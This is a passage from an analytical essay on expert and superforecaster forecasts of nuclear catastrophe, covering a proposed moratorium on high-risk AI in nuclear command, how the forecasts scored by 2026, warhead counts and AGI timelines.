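The 2024 study only partly reproduced another XPT result. In 2022, participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. In 2024, the third of experts who best predicted their colleagues' median for catastrophe gave a median of 2%, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 25% for the worst third. But experts who were better at predicting their colleagues' forecasts of events by 2030 generally gave higher estimates of catastrophe. Which experts seem well informed depends on which predictions FRI scores, so skill at predicting colleagues' answers is a poor reason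 to prefer the lower estimates.

### Six policies, one of them about AI

In the second survey, participants estimated how much each of six general policies would reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. They also forecast how likely states were to adopt each policy within three years.

| Policy | Risk reduction: experts | Risk reduction: superforecasters | Adoption: experts | Adoption: superforecasters |
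|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Reviews by each nuclear-armed state of how it might launch by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Assessment of AI in nuclear command, and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
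| Treaty ending production of material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | | |

The experts ranked the AI policy as the second most effective, tied with the reviews, and thought it the most likely of the six to be adopted. They put its chances of adoption at 20%, or 30% if a non-profit campaign received $500 million.

The policy would apply to the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. By 2027 these states would agree on how to judge the risk of an AI model in nuclear command, control and communications. They would consider properties of the model, such as its error rate and its vulnerability to cyberattack, as well as how important its task is and how independently it acts. They would then suspend the uses they judged too dangerous and could keep the rest. They would also begin talks on AI-enabled cyberattacks against command systems.

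Among experts, 78% thought this would reduce the risk and 22% thought it would make no difference. For superforecasters the figures were 86% and 14%. Nobody in either group thought it would increase the risk.

### From the AI policy to AI's share

Suppose that the policy works only by preventing wars that AI would otherwise cause, and that it prevents a fraction *e* of them. Then

reduction in risk = *e* × AI's share of the risk

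AI's share would be 20% for the experts and 7% for the superforecasters if the policy prevented every such war, and 40% and 14% if it prevented only half. On this reading, the survey gives a minimum that should be below the true share, because the policy leaves out AI in conventional weapons and in the command systems of India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

That reading is doubtful, because five rival powers that negotiated such an agreement might come to trust one another more, which would make war less likely for reasons unrelated to AI. Williams and colleagues told participants to ignore what a policy's adoption would reveal about relations between states and to count only what the policy causes, which includes trust that grows out of the negotiations.

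The test ban suggests how much of the 20% could have come from this kind of general approval. Ratifying it has nothing to do with AI, yet the experts estimated that it would reduce the risk by 10%, and the superforecasters by 5%. If participants would estimate about the same reduction for any sensible agreement between nuclear powers, only 10 percentage points of the experts' figure and 2 of the superforecasters' are specific to AI. This is only a rough benchmark, because the test ban may reduce the risk in ways other agreements wouldn't.

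The experts' estimate also looks high given their views on who might fight. They attributed roughly 20% to 25% of the risk to conflict between Russia and NATO and 10% to 15% to conflict between China and the United States, the two cases in which the policy would bind the nuclear powers on both sides. If it reduced the risk only in those two cases, it would have to cut that risk by at least half to lower the total by 20%. It could also help in a Korean war, since American forces would be involved, but it would not limit North Korea. Many experts probably gave a round number for a policy they liked without working through the risk region by region.

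The median reduction in absolute terms was smaller than you would expect from the percentages. A 20% cut in a 5% risk would be one percentage point, but the experts' median reduction was 0.5 points, or 10% of their median forecast. The superforecasters' median reduction was 0.04 points, or 4% of their median forecast of 1%. The median percentage reduction multiplied by the median forecast doesn't have to equal the median absolute reduction, so either 10% or 20% is a defensible figure for the typical expert.

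The survey also measured only the harm that the suspended uses would do. The policy would let states keep AI that they considered safe, so any wars that such AI prevents would not show up in the answers. For someone who thinks AI will greatly improve early warning, AI's net share could be lower than 7% or even negative.

The 2024 answers are still more informative than those from 2022, when every published median was compatible with AI contributing nothing to nuclear risk. In 2024, more than three quarters of each group thought that restricting AI in nuclear command would make a catastrophe less likely. Anyone who attributed this effect to the reduced use of AI must have believed that some uses of AI add to the danger. The uses that the policy covers seem likely to account for somewhere between a few per cent and a fifth of the risk.

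### Will AI enter nuclear command at all?

AI can mislead a nuclear command system only if someone builds it into the system or if it corrupts the information the system receives from outside. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, who come from the top 2% of forecasters on the site by past accuracy, about the first possibility. The Institute for Security and Technology had imagined worst-case scenarios between the United States and China and worked backwards to the trends that would have to combine to produce them.

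The main question was whether each country would have made an artificial neural network an essential part of its nuclear command system by the start of 2028. Selecting targets, planning missile trajectories and removing noise from signals counted, even if an older system checked the results, but war games did not. Resolving the question would require credible public reports of the integration by 2038.

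The median forecast was 20% for the United States and 15% for China. The forecasters thought China was more likely to do it, because China had made AI a national priority and had fewer old systems to replace. But their forecast for China was lower because they thought it was less likely to be found out. One forecaster gave the following estimates.

United States: 60% chance of integration × 35% chance that it becomes public = 21%

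China: 70% × 15% = 10.5%

The published medians are therefore mainly forecasts of disclosure. If this forecaster is right, the chance that American nuclear command would depend on a neural network by 2028 is three times the published 20%.

That error would carry over into any estimate of AI's share of the risk. If integration would double the risk of nuclear war and has a 20% chance of happening, the overall risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 times what it would be without AI, and AI's share is 0.2/1.2, or 17%. If integration has a 60% chance of happening, the overall risk is 1.6 times as high, and AI's share is 38%.

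The doubling is invented, and Wehsener and colleagues report no forecast that could replace it. They did not ask how likely a nuclear war was or how AI would change it. The forecasters also expected the first uses of AI to be limited, such as cleaning up signals or planning trajectories, with conventional software running alongside. These uses would count as integration but might add almost nothing to the risk.

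The remaining questions mostly concerned tension between the United States and China. The forecasters gave a 19% chance of an air or naval incident before 2028 with military casualties, and a 27% chance that China would take military action in contested territory with at least five deaths. They gave a 5% chance that China would abandon its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and an 8% chance of a Chinese nuclear test. They expected the United States to deploy armed uncrewed vessels by about September 2025 and China to do so by about May 2026. The organisers regarded such deployments as a possible sign of greater openness to military AI.

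The project asked how likely AI was to enter nuclear command, and the 2024 survey asked how much the danger would fall if states kept the riskiest kinds of AI out. The two would have been more useful combined, but they asked different people, two years apart, about different uses of AI.

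## How the forecasts had fared by 2026

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. (The tournament had 59 questions, so the total of 172 presumably counts each deadline separately.) Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on those 38. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. The nuclear questions that came due provided almost no evidence about whose forecasts were better.

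### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

The resolved questions covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong* by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy, which is the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles if scores follow a bell curve. This difference was not statistically significant. The educated members of the public whom FRI surveyed scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

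Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that gives every disaster a probability of zero will outscore any careful forecaster until a disaster happens, so losing to it reflects less badly on the forecasters than it might seem. But the result leaves little evidence that individual participants could foresee a break in a trend.

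Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. The medians did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat trend extrapolation. This gives some support to FRI's practice of reporting medians, at least for questions that resolve within a few years.

### AI progress

The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

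| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups gave each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance, and the Olympiad result surprised them most. The ratios measure how strongly each outcome favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. The outcomes are not independent, because language models improved at many things at once, and anyone who underestimated that general improvement would have been wrong on all four. The combined evidence in the experts' favour is therefore much weaker than the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were independent,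 though probably stronger than the 3.7 to 1 from the Olympiad alone.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology, which helps explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. It is therefore unclear whether the AI experts were more accurate because they knew something about AI or because they shared specialists' usual optimism about the pace of their own field.

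### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run risk forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore gives readers little reason to prefer either the high or the low estimates of risk by 2100.

This is a weak test. Each participant answered only some of the 38 questions, so luck affected individual scores a lot and would hide a modest correlation. The questions also rewarded opposite habits. Someone who expected rapid change would have done well on AI and badly on hydrogen, while someone who gave very low probabilities to everything would have gained on the disasters that didn't occur and lost on the Olympiad. An overall score combines these results, so it can't show whether the people who foresaw AI progress were also more worried about AI, which is the comparison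 that matters most for the AI forecasts.

### The nuclear questions

No nuclear weapon killed anyone in an attack between the start of the tournament and the end of 2024. Every group had thought this very likely, so they all scored well. The superforecasters' forecast of a 1.5% chance of such an attack gets a Brier penalty of 0.000225, and the nuclear experts' forecast of 2% gets 0.0004.

Every group also correctly forecast that there would be nine nuclear-armed states in 2024. The same nine still had nuclear weapons in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose annual count of the world's warheads is a standard reference (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

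Scoring the warhead forecasts is harder because there are two counts. The Forecasting Research Institute labels the question "Total Nuclear Warheads" in its table but elsewhere describes it as a question about military stockpiles. SIPRI estimated that there were 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 9,614 of them in military stockpiles (Federation of American Scientists, 2025). Most of the rest were retired weapons that Russia and the United States had yet to dismantle. The United Nations (2025) gives almost the same figures, about 12,300 and 9,600.

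| Group | Error if the question means all warheads | Error if it means military stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.7% too high | 32% too high |
| Nuclear expert (one person) | 19% too low | 3.5% too high |
| Non-domain experts | 0.7% too low | 26% too high |
| General x-risk experts | 2.1% too high | 30% too high |

The lone nuclear expert had almost certainly counted only warheads in the military stockpiles, while the other groups had evidently counted all warheads. All of their forecasts were good when compared with the matching totals. The large gap between the nuclear expert and the superforecasters is therefore not evidence of how much disarmament either expected by 2024. This weakens the Forecasting Research Institute's tentative conclusion that superforecasters expected more proliferation than experts, since the expert warhead figure was part of the evidence for it.

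The forecasts for 2030 may separate the participants better. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the total number of warheads fell by 54, to 12,187, while military stockpiles grew by about 130, to 9,745. The nuclear expert's 2030 forecast of 10,390 would require the stockpiles to keep growing at about their recent pace, by 129 a year. The superforecasters' 12,900 would require the total to rise by about 143 a year. That is possible if dismantlement nearly stops, and SIPRI expects it to slow while new deployments accelerate. The general x-risk experts' 11,500 would require the total to fall by about 137 a year, which looks much less likely.

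One year's change is an unreliable basis for these projections. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, explain that part of the increase came from a reassessment of Russia's forces rather than new weapons. They estimate that Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads, while the head of US Strategic Command put the number at about 4,600 in March 2026. That difference is larger than a year's growth in the world's stockpiles. The data for scoring the 2030 question may also be worse than the data available in 2022, because the New START treaty, under which Russia and the United States had exchanged data on their strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and Britain and France have stopped publishing the size of their arsenals.

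### What one quiet period can show

The absence of nuclear attacks might seem to favour the superforecasters, who gave the lower probability. It does, but by a negligible amount. A forecaster who said 1.5% gave a 98.5% chance to what actually happened, and one who said 2% gave it a 98% chance. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of those two numbers:

98.5% / 98% = 1.005

A reader who began by thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now favour the lower one by 50.13% to 49.87%. Each quiet period multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.0051, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 589 quiet periods in a row. At about two and a half years each, that is roughly 1,500 years, assuming that the risk stayed the same throughout.

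A nuclear attack would also have been weak evidence about which forecast was better. It would have favoured the 2% forecast over the 1.5% forecast by a factor of 2 / 1.5 = 1.33, raising an undecided reader's confidence in the 2% forecast from 50% to only 57%. The two medians are so close that hardly any single event could distinguish them. Years without an attack are better evidence against much higher forecasts. If someone had given a 50% chance of a deadly nuclear attack by the end of 2024, the absence of one would favour the superforecasters over that person by almost 2 to 1.

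The next deadline, in 2030, will add very little evidence about whether the superforecasters or the nuclear experts forecast better. If no nuclear attack kills more than 1,000 people by then, the result will again favour the superforecasters' 4% over the nuclear experts' 4.5% by a factor of only 1.005. If there is no nuclear catastrophe by then, the result will favour the superforecasters' 0.5% over the nuclear experts' 1% by the same factor. A single mathematics contest distinguished the superforecasters from the AI experts far more strongly, with a ratio of 3.7.

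### AI timelines in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a new panel in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

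In 2022, the superforecasters' median date for an AI system passing a demanding Turing test was 2060, and the experts' was 2045. The gap has apparently narrowed from 15 years to three, with the superforecasters now expecting AI sooner, but the panels, the milestones and the form of the question all changed, so the figures can't show how far any one person moved. The experts' date is now five years later, even though AI had just advanced faster than they had forecast. The changes in the survey are a more likely explanation for this than a real shift in the experts' views.

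Forecasts that assume AGI arrives before 2100 also hide some disagreement. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving this century and another gives it 50%. Both could name 2050 as their median year on that assumption, yet the first thinks there is a 45% chance of AGI by 2050 and the second only 25%. The median expert in the 2026 survey put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, which implies a chance of about 40% by 2050.

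The superforecasters seem to have changed their minds. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%. The 2026 answers would imply a chance that low by as early as 2047 only if superforecasters gave AGI just a 26% chance of arriving before 2100. Part of the change could come from the definitions, because the 2022 definition also covered physical work, and a forecaster might expect AI to master office work decades before it can do plumbing.

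The dispute about timing has therefore probably narrowed, though nobody can say by how much. The dispute about danger may not have narrowed with it, because in 2022 the groups stayed far apart on extinction even when both assumed AGI by 2070. FRI does not appear to have repeated the XPT's catastrophe questions since then. Its latest estimate of nuclear risk seems to be the one Williams and colleagues published in October 2024.

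Participants also forecast in 2022 whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Nobody has scored probability forecasts over a period as long as the XPT's 78 years. The closest evidence on nuclear questions comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts, made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, against what had happened by 2022.

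The forecasters judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test. Researchers had chosen plausible candidates because countries like Iceland would have been too easy to predict. India, Pakistan and North Korea did so. Across both sets of forecasts, 12% of the 25-year questions resolved as yes.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did clearly better than the other forecasters. Their average Brier penalty was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others, and over 10 and 25 years they easily beat both a rule that predicted no change and one that was given the actual rate of proliferation in advance. They also raised fewer false alarms, so they weren't simply predicting proliferation everywhere because it was their subject. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared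 with 45% for the others.

Specialists had no such advantage in forecasting secessions and border changes. Their average penalty was 0.097, slightly worse than the others' 0.092. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy also declined two and a half times as fast on these questions. Expertise evidently helps with some long-range questions and not others, even within international politics.

Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about drawing conclusions from such small groups. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought a probability was 3% had to write zero. About 65% of the answers were zeros. The researchers had also deliberately picked things that change slowly, and they acknowledge that the period was placid.

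In 1997 the same people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table gives the average answers and the constant yearly risk that each implies.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Yearly risk | Others | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.51% | 13% | 1.38% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.47% | 18% | 0.79% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.68% | 30% | 0.71% |
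| 100 years | 40% | 0.51% | 42% | 0.54% |

The specialists gave lower probabilities of nuclear war for the first 25 years, and they scored better because no war occurred. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier penalty of 0.85 for the two resolved periods against 0.73 for the others. The specialists' lead on this question is therefore much weaker evidence of skill than their lead on proliferation, where some of the events happened and they had picked out the right countries.

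A reader who trusted the specialists because of their record would still learn little about the more distant risk, because the two groups' forecasts for 50 and 100 years were nearly identical. The study also gives no general reason to prefer low forecasts or high ones, since the nuclear specialists were the less worried group in 1997 but the more worried one in 2022.

Of the XPT's long-range questions, the one about the number of nuclear-armed states in 2050 most resembles the questions on which specialists succeeded. That number changes slowly, and it has known causes and some past cases to learn from. Neither a nuclear catastrophe nor an AI catastrophe has past cases, and AI has changed much faster than the quantities in the study. The 25-year results are a reason to think that some long-range forecasting has value, but they lend very little support to any particular probability of catastrophe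 by 2100.

### Does faster AI progress mean higher nuclear risk?

The superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress doesn't show that their 4% forecast for nuclear catastrophe was too low, even though AI might make nuclear war more likely. A mathematics score measures what a model can do, but nuclear risk depends on where armed forces use such models and how rival governments respond.

A forecaster who expects AI to add to the danger may still raise her total only slightly if she comes to expect AI sooner. Suppose her 4% includes 0.01 percentage points of risk a year from AI, beginning in 2060. AI then contributes 0.4 points by 2100. If she now expects the risk to begin in 2047, the 13 extra years add 0.13 points, and her total rises to 4.13%. If she had attributed half of the 4% to AI, or 0.05 points a year, her total would rise to 4.65%. A forecaster who thinks AI prevents more nuclear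 wars than it causes should lower her forecast when she expects AI sooner.

Faster progress could also raise the yearly risk, for example if armed forces adopt new systems before they understand them. There is little public evidence about whether they are doing so in nuclear command. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems, despite the secrecy around them. It is usually assumed to do mainly supporting work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces. If that is right, better models have not automatically led to the riskier uses in targeting, crisis advice and launch decisions.

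If a superforecaster responded to the AI results by raising her forecast of AI catastrophe to 4%, the limit that the 2022 medians place on AI's share of nuclear risk would no longer apply, but she could still believe that the share is small.

The misses on AI are not evidence about the judgment of the nuclear experts, who were different people. They are more relevant to the superforecasters, who answered both sets of questions and may have relied too heavily on past trends in both. If they did, and nuclear danger has been growing faster than those trends suggest, their nuclear forecasts are probably too low as well.

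SIPRI thinks the risk of nuclear war has grown, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. It cites the end of arms control between Russia and the United States, growing reliance on nuclear weapons, and less communication between some nuclear-armed states. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Forecasters can disagree about what that episode shows, as they did about the near misses of the Cold War.
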